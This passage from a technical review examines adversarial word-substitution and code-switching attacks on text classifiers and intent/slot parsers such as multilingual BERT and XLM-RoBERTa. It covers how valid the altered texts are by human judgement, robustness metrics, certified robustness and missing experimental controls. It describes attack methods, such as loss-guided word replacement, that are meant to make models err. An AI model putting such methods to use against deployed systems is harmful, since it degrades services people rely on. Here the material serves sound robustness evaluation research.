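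But some texts are easier to paraphrase than others, which raises the chance that all the replacements in a text are valid. Suppose 44% of replacements are valid in half the texts and 4% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the chance that three replacements are all valid rises from 1.4% to 4.3%. In the extreme case, where the replacements in a text are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The 24% comes from only 100 replacements, so it has a margin of error of about eight points. Even in the extreme case, and at the top of that margin, about two thirds of TextFooler's successes would fail this standard. The conclusion that most fail is therefore well supported, but the data are too limited for a figure as exact as 96%.

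The reason so many replacements fail is clearest for PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet. Workers accepted 21% of its replacements when they saw only the two words, and 13% when they saw the context. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on news articles, using software to decide which sense each original word had. Of the 26,600 replacements, about 20% were synonyms for that sense and 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. For example, "blood" was replaced with "lineage" in a sentence saying that a scientist had analysed a politician's blood.

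These shares are approximate because the software can pick the wrong sense, and WordNet divides meanings so finely that a synonym listed under a neighbouring sense may still fit. Even a synonym in the right sense can sound odd. In "I highly recommend it", Chiang and Lee accept only "commend" as a replacement for "recommend", though few reviewers would write it.

Other sources of candidates contained even fewer synonyms. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and BERT's 30 best guesses for a hidden word included an average of 0.08. Chiang and Lee treat nearly all the remaining candidates as unsuitable, but nobody rated them, and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute.

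### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study, with results that look far better for the attacks. In it, 378 people read more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants first saw each text on its own and said whether it was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw originals and altered versions together and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered versions kept the meaning.

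People correctly labeled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They correctly labeled 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the result for the originals. The table compares these results with the earlier estimates for the attacks that both groups studied.

| Attack | Single replacements valid (Hauser and colleagues) | Whole attacks valid, estimated (Hauser and colleagues) | Right label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning kept, 1–4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
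|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 1.70 |

The attacks rank in the same order in every column, but the levels differ because the questions were different. A review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, so a reader can still recognise a complaint after the attack has garbled half of it. Changing more words made the texts less clear and lowered the ratings for meaning, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no effect on how often people chose the right label. There were also only two labels, so a reader who understood nothing would be right half the time, and BAE's 55.4% is close to that.

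The right test of whether the model has made a real error is whether the altered text keeps its original label, and most of TextFooler's successes on these reviews pass it. However, they often don't read like something a reviewer would write. Participants suspected that a computer was involved in 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They also saw grammatical errors in 38.9% of all the altered texts, while LanguageTool, an automatic proofreader, found them in 17.7%.

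A tester can't assume that 85.9% of altered requests would also keep their labels. A flight request may keep its intent even when heavily altered, but a slot label can depend on a single preposition.

Smaller studies vary as much as these do. In *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd workers judged a sample of the new attack's results. They correctly labelled 87% of the altered film reviews and 93% of the originals, but the researchers had removed ratings with large disagreements. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), which used financial news, only 59% of the new attack's examples and 50% of a rival attack's kept their label. Its researchers note that there are no standard settings for measuring this.

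Some of the variation comes from how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-written text, reports that three annotators found at least 92% of 300 sampled rewrites "fluent and topically faithful". This standard would be too loose for a slot tagger, because replacing "flights to Boston" with "flights from Boston" keeps the topic but changes the meaning.

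### Whether code-switched requests sound natural

Birshert and Artemova wanted their altered requests to resemble real code-switching, but left checking this to future work. That resemblance affects how well their scores estimate performance with bilingual users, even when every label is correct.

Bilingual speakers borrow phrases more often than single words, according to the linguistic work that Tan and Joty cite. Birshert and Artemova's attacks choose words one at a time and for the damage they do. Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, show how much the choice of word matters. They give three ways to mix English and Hindi in "I conduct research on code-mixing":

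| Sentence | Judgement | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| main code-mixing par research karta hoon | acceptable | 4 |
| I do shodhkarya on code-mixing | grammatical but unnatural | 2 |
| main conduct research code-mixing par | unacceptable | 2 |

The natural version puts English nouns into a Hindi sentence and switches languages most often. The second version puts a Hindi noun for "research" into an English sentence, which is the kind of change a word-replacement attack makes.

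The best-known rule about where speakers can switch languages is the equivalence constraint, which the linguist Shana Poplack proposed in 1980. It allows a switch only where the word order of both languages agrees. English puts "cheap" before "flights", while Spanish normally puts "baratos" after "vuelos", so a speaker should not switch between the adjective and the noun, as in "show baratos flights". Replacing both words in place gives "show baratos vuelos", which has the wrong order for Spanish.

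Birshert and Artemova's search has no such rule. Tan and Joty's phrase-level attack, Bumblebee, has a weaker form of it, a grammar rule that would reject "vuelos" after "baratos" but allow "baratos" before "flights".

Both of Birshert and Artemova's printed examples happen to respect word order where it matters. Portuguese puts "disponíveis" after the noun, as the English request does with "available" in "flights available", and "what sind die flights" follows both English and German order. The German example is still doubtful because, according to matrix-language theory, the language that supplies the frame normally also supplies grammatical words such as "are". Here the frame is English, but "sind" ("are") and "die" ("the") are German.

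A tester shouldn't reject sentences on these rules alone. Kodali and colleagues cite counterexamples to them and describe an earlier study of 429 sentences in which English–Spanish bilinguals showed no clear preference between sentences based on one theory and those based on the other.

People who mix languages often write everything in one alphabet, so Hindi words appear in Latin letters. Tan and Joty mostly kept each language's own script because transliteration has no standard spelling, but they tried both on English–Hindi sentences. Under attack, the large XLM-RoBERTa model scored 61.4% with Hindi words in their own script and 42.0% with the same words in Latin letters. Multilingual BERT fell from 37.7% to 23.4%. A test that inserts Chinese or Japanese characters into English requests may therefore be easier than the messages some users type, which is another reason to doubt that a score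 under attack is a lower bound.

Word-by-word translation also produces wrong senses, but the 75% found for PWWS does not apply to it, because a translator returns its most likely translation rather than every listed synonym. Tan and Joty recommend PolyGloss, which has a filter for wrong senses, over Bumblebee when the meaning of individual words matters most.

Kodali and colleagues collected the largest later set of human ratings. Indian students whose mother tongue is Hindi rated the acceptability of 16,642 English–Hindi sentences from 1 to 5, with three raters per sentence. About 10,700 sentences were synthetic, built from parallel translations according to the two grammatical theories, and the rest were unaltered tweets. Most of the tweets were rated highly, but ratings of the synthetic sentences were spread across the whole scale, so following a grammatical theory isn't enough to make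 a sentence sound natural.

Simple counts of language mixing didn't identify the bad sentences. In the synthetic set, sentences with more switches were rated slightly lower (a correlation of −0.2), and the proportion of mixed words had no significant effect. All the measures together explained less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. XLM-RoBERTa's sentence probabilities predicted the ratings somewhat better. But Birshert and Artemova attack models built on XLM-RoBERTa, so a tester in their position would be using the same encoder to score sentences chosen to cause errors in models built on it.

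A model trained to predict human ratings is more promising. Kodali and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the ratings, and its predictions for synthetic sentences with Hindi in its own script were off by 0.53 points on average, while two human raters differed by 0.78. A tester could use such a model to sort altered requests before people read them, but would first need ratings for the right pair of languages. The existing ratings also cover sentences that were not chosen to raise a model's loss, and requests from an attack may well sound worse than those.

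### A checking procedure for short requests

Requests of about ten words are short enough that people can read all of them. Kodali and colleagues' raters took about 30 seconds per synthetic sentence. At that speed, one person could rate the 893 requests in the ATIS test set in a little over seven hours. Labelling slots takes longer, so a tester may prefer to label only a sample.

1. Before anyone reads the requests, remove obvious faults by program, such as repeated words ("Flugnummer Flugnummer") and BIO labels that start with I.
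2. Draw at least 100 altered requests that the model got wrong and 100 that it got right, and mix in some originals. With 100 of each, the margin of error is up to ten points.
3. Give them in random order to at least two people who speak both languages. Have them mark the intent and slots without seeing the original request, the answer key or the model's prediction. Their disagreements with the key on the originals show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
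4. On the same pass, ask how natural each request sounds, from 1 to 5. If the words are transliterated, tell the readers to ignore spelling.
5. Only then show the original beside the altered version, highlight the changes, and ask whether they preserve the meaning. Leave out deliberate changes of slot value, which are supposed to alter it.
6. Where the readers agree on labels that differ from the key, count the request as invalid. Where they disagree with each other, ask a third person.
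7. Put the shares of valid requests into the formula at the start of this section, and report the corrected accuracy next to the raw one. Report the ratings for meaning and naturalness separately, since a request can fail on either and still have the right labels.

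## Measuring robustness to word replacement

Birshert and Artemova report that their word-level attack cut average semantic accuracy, the share of requests for which the model gets the intent and every slot right, from 83% to 14% for models trained in all seven languages. On the 893 requests in the ATIS test set, those averages would mean about 741 fully correct requests before the attack and 125 after it.

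### Accuracy, success rate and relative drop

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test requests that the model gets right after the attack has altered them, which here is 125/893, or 14.0%. The attack success rate is the share of the 741 requests the model got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. If no wrong parse became right, there are 741 − 125 = 616 of these, and the success rate is 616/741, or 83.1%. The relative drop is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, which is also 83.1%.

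The last two figures agree only because no wrong parse became right. If 20 of the 125 parses that were correct after the attack had been wrong before it, only 105 of the original 741 correct parses would have survived. The success rate would then be 85.8%, with the other two scores unchanged. The open-source library TextAttack avoids this complication by skipping inputs that the model already gets wrong. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example in which a model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. The attack changed 128 of those to wrong answers, so the success rate was 81.5% and the after-attack accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%. Birshert and Artemova's printed algorithm does not skip inputs that the model already gets wrong and alters every request.

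Each score can mislead on its own. After-attack accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that fell from 83% to 14% from one that fell from 20% to 14%. The attack success rate and the relative drop can be low even for a model that was inaccurate to begin with. If a model gets only ten requests right before the attack and nine of them after it, the success rate is only 10%, but the model is useless. Some papers also use "accuracy under attack" for the share of originally correct inputs that the model still gets right, which here would be 125/741, or 16.9%. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

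A score $p$ measured on $n$ requests has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

That gives 14.0% ± 2.3 points for after-attack accuracy and 83.1% ± 2.7 points for the success rate, which has the smaller denominator. The 6,251 requests in the seven languages of MultiATIS++ are translations of the same 893, so averaging over the languages shrinks the margin less than 6,251 separate requests would.

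To compare two models, a tester should look at the requests on which they differ. Suppose a second model gets 150 altered requests right, 25 more than the first. It succeeds on 55 where the first fails, and fails on 30 where the first succeeds. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √(55 + 30), or 18 requests, so the second model's lead is probably real. If the tester treated the two scores as independent samples, the margin would be about 30 requests and the lead would look like chance.

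### Words changed, similarity and queries

Three other measures describe the attack more than the model. Jin and colleagues report all of them for TextFooler.

The share of words changed is the number of replaced words divided by the length of the text, so the same percentage can represent very different numbers of replacements. When TextFooler attacked BERT on fake-news articles, which average 885 words, it changed 11.7% of the words, or about 100 per article. In an eight-word sentence, the same percentage would be about one word. An average also doesn't show how much the number of changes varies between attacks. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found that 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on short film reviews changed a single word, compared with 17% on news.

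Similarity scores vary with the kind of text. TextFooler's examples against BERT had an average similarity of 0.86 on long film reviews and 0.57 on news. The gap is probably due partly to length and the share of words changed, since a long text with a few replacements stays close to the original. Morris and colleagues showed with a stricter version of TextFooler that success rates depend heavily on the similarity threshold, so a tester should publish the threshold with the success rate.

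The number of queries measures how much work the search takes, but not the work of preparing the attack, which can be substantial. It also doesn't measure how much the extra queries improve the results. On short film reviews, for example, Yoo and colleagues' evolutionary searches used several times as many queries as beam search for much the same success rate.

### Why intents, slots and whole parses need separate scores

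Small losses on individual slots add up to a large loss on whole requests. Suppose an attack lowers intent accuracy from 98% to 95%, and the chance of getting each slot value right from 97% to 85%. If the errors are independent and there are no others, the chance of a fully correct parse is the intent accuracy multiplied by the slot accuracy once for each value:

| Slot values in the request | Fully correct before | Fully correct after |
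|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 49.6% |
| 6 | 81.6% | 35.8% |

When a request has four slot values, a fall of 3 points in intent accuracy and 12 in slot accuracy becomes a fall of 37 points in semantic accuracy, which is measured on whole parses. A tester who publishes only semantic accuracy can't tell whether the model now confuses intents or makes one slot error in many requests. These problems need different repairs, and confusing intents may send the user to the wrong service.

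A reader also can't work out semantic accuracy from the other two scores, because real errors aren't independent. For example, a model might get 60 slot values wrong, or 15%, across 100 requests with four values each. Those errors could affect as few as 15 requests, if they come four to a request, or as many as 60, if they come one to a request. With every intent correct, semantic accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 85%.

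### Is accuracy under attack a lower bound?

Birshert and Artemova propose that a model's score under attack can serve as a lower bound on its score with real code-switching. The idea appears earlier in Tan and Joty, who compare it to worst-case analysis. To test it, three accuracies have to be kept apart:

- $R$, the worst-case accuracy: the share of requests that the model gets right in every valid version the attack is allowed to produce.
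- $A$, the after-attack accuracy: the share it gets right in the version the search returned.
- $S$, the accuracy on the versions that real bilingual speakers would use.

If every altered request is valid, then $A \ge R$, because any request that fails during the search has failed in one of the allowed versions, while a request that survives may still fail in a version the search never tried. Any valid attack therefore gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, even if its search is crude.

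If the allowed versions include everything real speakers say, then $S \ge R$ as well. Both $A$ and $S$ are then at least as large as $R$, but either could be larger than the other. For example, worst-case accuracy ($R$) could be 10%, accuracy with real speakers ($S$) 12% and after-attack accuracy ($A$) 14%. To make $A$ a lower bound on $S$, the tester needs a search that finds the worst case and candidates that cover real speech.

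Some searches come much closer to the worst case than others. Using the same candidates from counter-fitted word vectors, Yoo and colleagues fooled BERT on 29.9% of Yelp reviews with a single pass in random order and on 47.2% with particle swarm optimisation. A tester who ran only the first search would have overestimated the worst-case accuracy on the attacked texts by at least 17 percentage points.

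In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used texts short enough to test every allowed combination of changes, so they could measure how much a search for harmful changes overstates a model's robustness. A character-level model for film reviews, trained on adversarial examples, had 74.9% accuracy against a search for harmful typos but only 25.8% when they tried every allowed combination. For a word-level model tested with synonyms, the figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. The gap was probably smaller because there were fewer synonym combinations for the search to miss.

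The second condition almost certainly fails. Real speakers change word order, borrow phrases and spell words in another alphabet, and a word-by-word translator reproduces none of this. They may also make different requests than the people whose questions went into ATIS in the early 1990s.

Invalid replacements, such as the noun "Buch" for the verb "book", lower $A$. This makes $A$ more likely to be below $S$, but only by making the estimate worse. It also means that $A$ is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case over valid requests.

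Real speakers don't choose their words to confuse a parser, so they may well get better results than the attack suggests. Tan and Joty cite as support an earlier finding that a model hardened against altered word endings also had lower perplexity on dialect text. This suggests that robustness to an attack and performance on real variation can improve together, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of either.

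### Proving robustness instead of searching for failures

A search can show that a model fails, but unless it is exhaustive it can't show that the model never does. Certified robustness supplies the missing half. *SAFER* (2020) defines a model as certifiably robust on an input if it gives the correct prediction for every allowed combination of replacements. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a tester can prove this. Since some robust inputs may lack a proof, certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy:

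$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a valid attack}.$$

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured both ends on 1,000 IMDB film reviews. Each word had up to eight similar words as candidates, and the median review had $10^{31}$ possible versions. Their attack was a genetic search. These are the results for a convolutional network, an older type of model that reads a few neighbouring words at a time:

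| Training | Proved correct | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random replacements added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To make the proofs succeed | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the worst-case accuracy must lie within a range of less than one point. In the middle row, it could be almost anything up to 35.2%, because the proofs fail on nearly every review. The third model's guarantee came with lower accuracy on unaltered reviews, about 81% instead of 89%. After training, certification took five seconds for the 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

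The method behind these proofs is interval bound propagation. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, whichever replacements the attacker chooses. Here is a made-up classifier that has to recognise "cheap flights" as a request with the intent "flight" rather than "airfare". Each word has a vector of two numbers, and the attacker may use any combination of these words:

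| Position | Allowed words | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap (0.2, 0.5), affordable (0.5, 0.4), budget (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 2 | flights (0.9, 0.1), flight (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The classifier adds the two vectors to get $s_1$ and $s_2$, passes each through one unit, and computes a margin, the score for "flight" minus the score for "airfare". It chooses "flight" when the margin is positive.

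| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| $s_2$ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| $a = \max(0,\, s_1 - 0.5)$ | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| $b = \max(0,\, s_2 - 0.2)$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| margin $= 2a - b + 0.1$ | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The lowest margin combines the lowest $a$ with the highest $b$, because a higher $b$ lowers the margin for "flight": 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the tester knows the classifier is right on all six versions without running any of them.

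The true lowest margin is 0.3, for "cheap flight". The interval is wider than necessary because it combines the lowest $a$, which requires "budget" in the first position, with the highest $b$, which requires "cheap" there. If the constant in the margin were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the bound would fall to −0.1 and the proof would fail, although the classifier would still be right every time.

This slack builds up across layers. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT. Other methods, including *SAFER*, make many randomly changed copies of the input and combine the model's predictions on them. If one label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small attack can change the combined prediction. In *Text-CRS* (2023), the guarantee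 covers all synonym replacements whose total shift in the word vectors stays within a calculated radius.

A certificate covers only the replacements on its list, so Jia and colleagues' proofs for English neighbours don't extend to German translations. To certify a whole parse from a joint model, a tester would also need a positive margin for the intent and for every word's slot label. For short requests with a single translation per word, an exhaustive search gives the exact answer without a proof.

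### S-GBT and its 90.7%

In 2025, Bouri and Saoud, in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, proposed limiting how steeply a model's outputs can change. Their growth bound matrix (GBM) contains a number $M_{ij}$ for each output $i$ and input coordinate $j$, which is at least as large as the slope of that output anywhere in the input range. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second set of numbers, $T_{ijk}$, that limit the curvature, or how fast the slopes themselves change. If a replacement moves the input by $\delta$, output $F_i$ changes by at most

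$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

During training, S-GBT penalises large values of both $M$ and $T$. The paper describes the result as a tighter guarantee, but the printed formula doesn't support that. Since $M$ covers the steepest slope in the range, the first sum is a valid limit by itself, and adding a second sum can only loosen it. Suppose there is one input, the slope is 0.5 at the original text and at most 2 elsewhere, the curvature is at most 1, and the replacement moves the input by 0.4. GBM limits the change to 2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and S-GBT limits it to 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.88. Curvature would help if the first sum used the slope at the original text instead of $M$, which would give a limit of 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. Penalising curvature may still make the trained model more robust, but that would need to be tested experimentally.

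The headline result is "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, compared with 67.3% for GBM. Although the 90.7% is called "certified", it is accuracy against one attack, particle swarm optimisation, rather than the share of questions for which someone proved that no replacement works.

The comparison with GBM is also problematic because the test items may have been selected differently. S-GBT's score covers 1,000 questions that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so it can exceed the model's ordinary accuracy of 63.3%. Bouri and Saoud say only that their 1,000 test items were randomly sampled, and the newer paper reprints their figures unchanged.

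| Convolutional network, Yahoo! Answers | GBM | S-GBT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Reported accuracy under attack | 67.3% | 90.7% |
| Share of all questions right under attack, if the reported figure covers only originally correct ones | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| The same share, if the reported figure covers all questions | 67.3% | does not apply |

S-GBT is ahead by 8 points if the GBM figure also covers only questions the model originally answered correctly, but behind by 10 if it covers a random sample of all questions. The random sample looks more likely, because every older score in the table is below the same model's accuracy without an attack. In either case, the reported gain of 23.4 points is not a gain in the share of questions answered correctly.

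Neither method is ready for a slot tagger. The S-GBT experiments cover convolutional and recurrent networks that classify whole texts. S-GBT also assumes that replacements don't change the number of words, which rules out replacing "nonstop" with "sin escalas". Bouri and Saoud say that GBM does not directly apply to tasks that label each word.

### Robustness to a single word

A success rate records whether an attack found a harmful change, but not how many there were to find. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues count them, for changes of one word. Their study, which the journal *Expert Systems* published in July 2025, starts from the sentences that a classifier gets right. For every word $w$ in the classifier's vocabulary $V$, the flip capability $\kappa(w)$ is the share of those sentences in which putting $w$ in place of some word changes the prediction. Single-word robustness is

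$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w),$$

the share of all pairs of a sentence and a vocabulary word in which the prediction stays correct wherever the word goes. With a vocabulary of four words whose flip capabilities are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, $\rho$ would be 62.5%.

A classifier can have a high $\rho$ and still be vulnerable to single-word attacks. For BERT, $\rho$ was 90.9% on news and 83.8% on short film reviews. Since the vocabulary has about 30,000 words, on average roughly 2,700 of them could flip the classification of a given news text and 4,900 that of a given review. The team's own attack, SP-Attack, replaces one word with one of the 50 most harmful, and succeeded on 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the reviews.

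Computing $\rho$ exactly for the news classifier took 197 hours on a GPU. A faster method uses gradients to try the most promising replacements first and stops after a set number of consecutive failures. Every flip it finds is real, but it can miss some, so its estimate of $\rho$ is an upper bound.

The definition of $\rho$ has no check on meaning or fluency, so replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" counts against a sentiment classifier that correctly changes its answer. SP-Attack does filter for similarity and fluency, and annotators judged that 87% of its news examples and 93% of its review examples kept their labels. But $\rho$ measures sensitivity to any word, so it is better for comparing classifiers on the same task than for estimating how often valid changes fool them.

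### Controls

The first control is random replacement. The tester uses the same candidates and replaces the same number of words in each request, but chooses the positions without looking at the loss. Tan and Joty's random baseline on sentence pairs, averaged over five runs, covered smaller models as well as the large one:

| Model | No attack | Random replacement | Loss-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
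| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 79.9% | 75.0% | 8.2% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 74.1% | 65.2% | 3.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | 65.7% | 59.2% | 4.5% |

Random mixing lowered the large model's score by 5 points and the base model's by 9. This difference is hard to see once the attack has pushed both scores close to zero. If random replacement had lowered the scores nearly as much as the search did, bad translations or a general weakness with mixed languages would be more likely explanations.

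An attack that visits words in random order also needs several runs. The average and spread across, say, five orders show how much of a difference between two models is due to chance. The tester should also report the share of requests that the model gets right in all five runs. This share can't be higher than the score from any one run, so for valid replacements it is a closer upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

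Each model in a comparison needs its own attack, with the same candidates and the same limit on queries. If the altered requests were chosen to fool one model, a second model may look more robust only because the search didn't target its weaknesses. A model also needs separate attacks before and after extra training. Jia and colleagues describe earlier work in which training against a fast attack left models vulnerable to a slower, more thorough one. Yoo and colleagues point out that TextFooler's comparison with an older genetic attack mixed the effects of search and filters, because the two attacks differed in both.

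Finally, the score needs a human validity rate, measured separately for the requests the model apparently got right and wrong. If the answer key still holds for 95% of the 125 it apparently got right and 60% of the 768 it apparently got wrong, accuracy on valid requests is about 20% instead of 14%.

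## What the attacks did to intent and slot predictions

Birshert and Artemova attacked two multilingual encoders, m-BERT (multilingual BERT, from 2018) and XLM-RoBERTa (from 2019). They fine-tuned each one twice on the flight requests of MultiATIS++. One version learned from all seven languages (English, German, Portuguese, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese), with 4,978 requests in each, and the other learned from the English requests alone. They published these results in 2021, averaged over the two encoders:

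| Training | Score | Before | Phrase-level attack | Word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven languages | Intent accuracy | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| | Slot F1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| | Semantic accuracy | 83% | 35% | 14% |
| English only | Intent accuracy | 92% | 80% | 77% |
| | Slot F1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Semantic accuracy | 60% | 10% | 5% |

Most of the failed parses had the right intent. Under the word-level attack, the models trained on all seven languages parsed 86% of requests incorrectly but got the intent wrong in only 12%. At least 74% of requests therefore had the right intent but an error in the slots. With such an error, an assistant could correctly identify a request for a flight but search for the wrong one.

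The paper also gives a second, lower set of scores for unaltered requests. Averaged over all languages, semantic accuracy was 79% for the models trained on everything and 26% for the English-only models, compared with 83% and 60% in the table. The scores probably differ because the attacks started from the English requests and inserted words from the other six languages, so the table's "before" scores are for English. If so, the English-only models averaged only about 20% on the other six languages.

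Even 60% is low for English. Chen and colleagues' BERT model, also trained only on English requests, reached 88.2% on the ordinary ATIS test set. Birshert and Artemova don't explain the shortfall. The English-only models may have had too little training, since the same number of passes through a dataset one seventh the size gives one seventh as many updates.

After the phrase-level attack, the models trained on all seven languages kept 42% of their original semantic accuracy, and the English-only models kept 17%. After the word-level attack, the figures were 17% and 8%. Birshert and Artemova conclude that the multilingual models cope much better with code-switching. However, some of the difference may come from comparing well-trained models with poorly trained ones, which makes it harder to tell how much the extra languages protected a model.

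### Why the slots fell further than the intents

The word-level attack cut slot F1 by 37% and intent accuracy by 10% for the models trained on all seven languages. The paper does not test why slot F1 fell more. At least four causes are plausible, and all of them could contribute.

Always predicting the most common intent in ATIS scores about 75%, so intent accuracy has little room to fall. Under attack, the English-only models scored 77%, barely above that baseline. The models trained on seven languages scored 88%. If all their errors fell on requests with other intents, they would have got about half of those requests wrong. The paper doesn't break the errors down by intent, so the real share could be much lower.

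Slot labels also seem more fragile than intents, whatever the attack. In *Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, Cao, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT joint model on ATIS requests with random misspellings. They added, changed or deleted characters in one word of a slot value, one word from its context, or both.

| ATIS requests | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
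|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.9% | 0.960 |
| Slot word misspelled | 93.0% | 0.819 |
| Context word misspelled | 97.4% | 0.790 |
| Both misspelled | 94.0% | 0.673 |

On average, the misspellings lowered slot F1 by 20.8% and intent accuracy by 3.2%. They were not chosen for the damage they did, so a loss-guided search can't explain this gap. Misspelling a context word hurt slot predictions more than misspelling the slot value itself, but hardly affected intent predictions. This fits the idea that the tagger relies on nearby words to label a value. Translated words may affect it differently, though, because BERT may break a misspelled word into pieces it has rarely seen together.

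The search may also have widened the gap. Cao and colleagues observe that the intent and slot parts of a joint loss often differ greatly in size, sometimes about tenfold. A change that maximises their sum can therefore raise the slot loss a lot and the intent loss very little. Cao and colleagues studied small shifts in word vectors, but the same imbalance could affect Birshert and Artemova's search, whose weighting of the two parts is unknown.

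The fourth possible cause is errors in the reference labels. The attack copies the intent label unchanged but has to assign slot labels to every new word, so a misaligned city name or a mistranslated airline name can lower the model's slot score without affecting its intent score.

### The missing controls

Birshert and Artemova report no human check of the altered requests and their labels, and no baseline with random replacements. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the search and how much any mixture of languages would have caused.

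They already had most of what they needed for the baseline, because they had written a version of the phrase-level attack to produce training data for a defence. This version has a 50% chance of replacing each word and never uses a model to choose replacements. Running it on the test requests would have shown how the models handle mixed sentences that weren't selected for difficulty. A closer control would also replace as many words as the real attack did, a number the paper doesn't report.

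Tan and Joty ran a random baseline on their sentence pairs, and it accounted for only about 5 of the 72 percentage points that the large XLM-RoBERTa model lost under the full attack. Random mixing could explain a larger share of the fall from 83% to 14% on flight requests, because a single slot error makes the whole parse wrong, whereas a sentence pair has only one label.

### Differences between languages

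Birshert and Artemova compared intent accuracy across languages and concluded that the closer two languages are, the better the models handle a mixture of them. This seems reasonable, but the attack also changes with the language. In the phrase-level attack, for example, the word aligner probably makes far more errors with Japanese than with French, and the model may score worse with Japanese words for that reason alone.

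Tan and Joty attacked the base-size XLM-RoBERTa model with English plus one other language at a time. The table below shows the model's accuracy on sentence pairs after their phrase-level attack. The last column gives the amount of text in that other language in XLM-RoBERTa's pretraining data.

| Language mixed into English | Accuracy under attack | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 56.3% | 61 GB |
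| Turkish | 55.8% | 21 GB |
| German | 55.4% | 67 GB |
| Russian | 54.3% | 278 GB |
| Chinese | 52.2% | 47 GB |
| Spanish | 50.1% | 53 GB |
| Afrikaans | 49.3% | 1.3 GB |
| French | 49.0% | 57 GB |
| Swahili | 38.5% | 1.6 GB |
| Filipino | 37.0% | 3.1 GB |
| Vietnamese | 36.3% | 137 GB |

Closeness to English doesn't predict these scores well. The model did better with Turkish and Chinese than with French, Spanish or Afrikaans (a close relative of Dutch). One reason may be Tan and Joty's grammar rule, which weakens the attack by leaving the search fewer options when a language orders words differently from English.

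Tan and Joty think the amount of pretraining text generally matters more than the type of language. Swahili and Filipino fit that explanation, but Afrikaans and Vietnamese are clear exceptions. They suggest Vietnamese may be an exception because it uses Latin letters but shares few words with English and places adjectives differently.

Mixing in four languages at once gave some support for the role of closeness between languages. Accuracy was 27.7% with Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish, and 12.5% with Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese. But the second group contains the two languages that did the most damage on their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the languages' similarity to each other.

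### Sentence pairs and questions

Tan and Joty's single-language scores are the fairest to compare with the results of Birshert and Artemova's attacks, which insert one language at a time. The base model's accuracy was 36% to 56% with one embedded language, but only 3.5% with fourteen. The very low scores that Tan and Joty emphasise come from sentences that almost no real speaker would produce.

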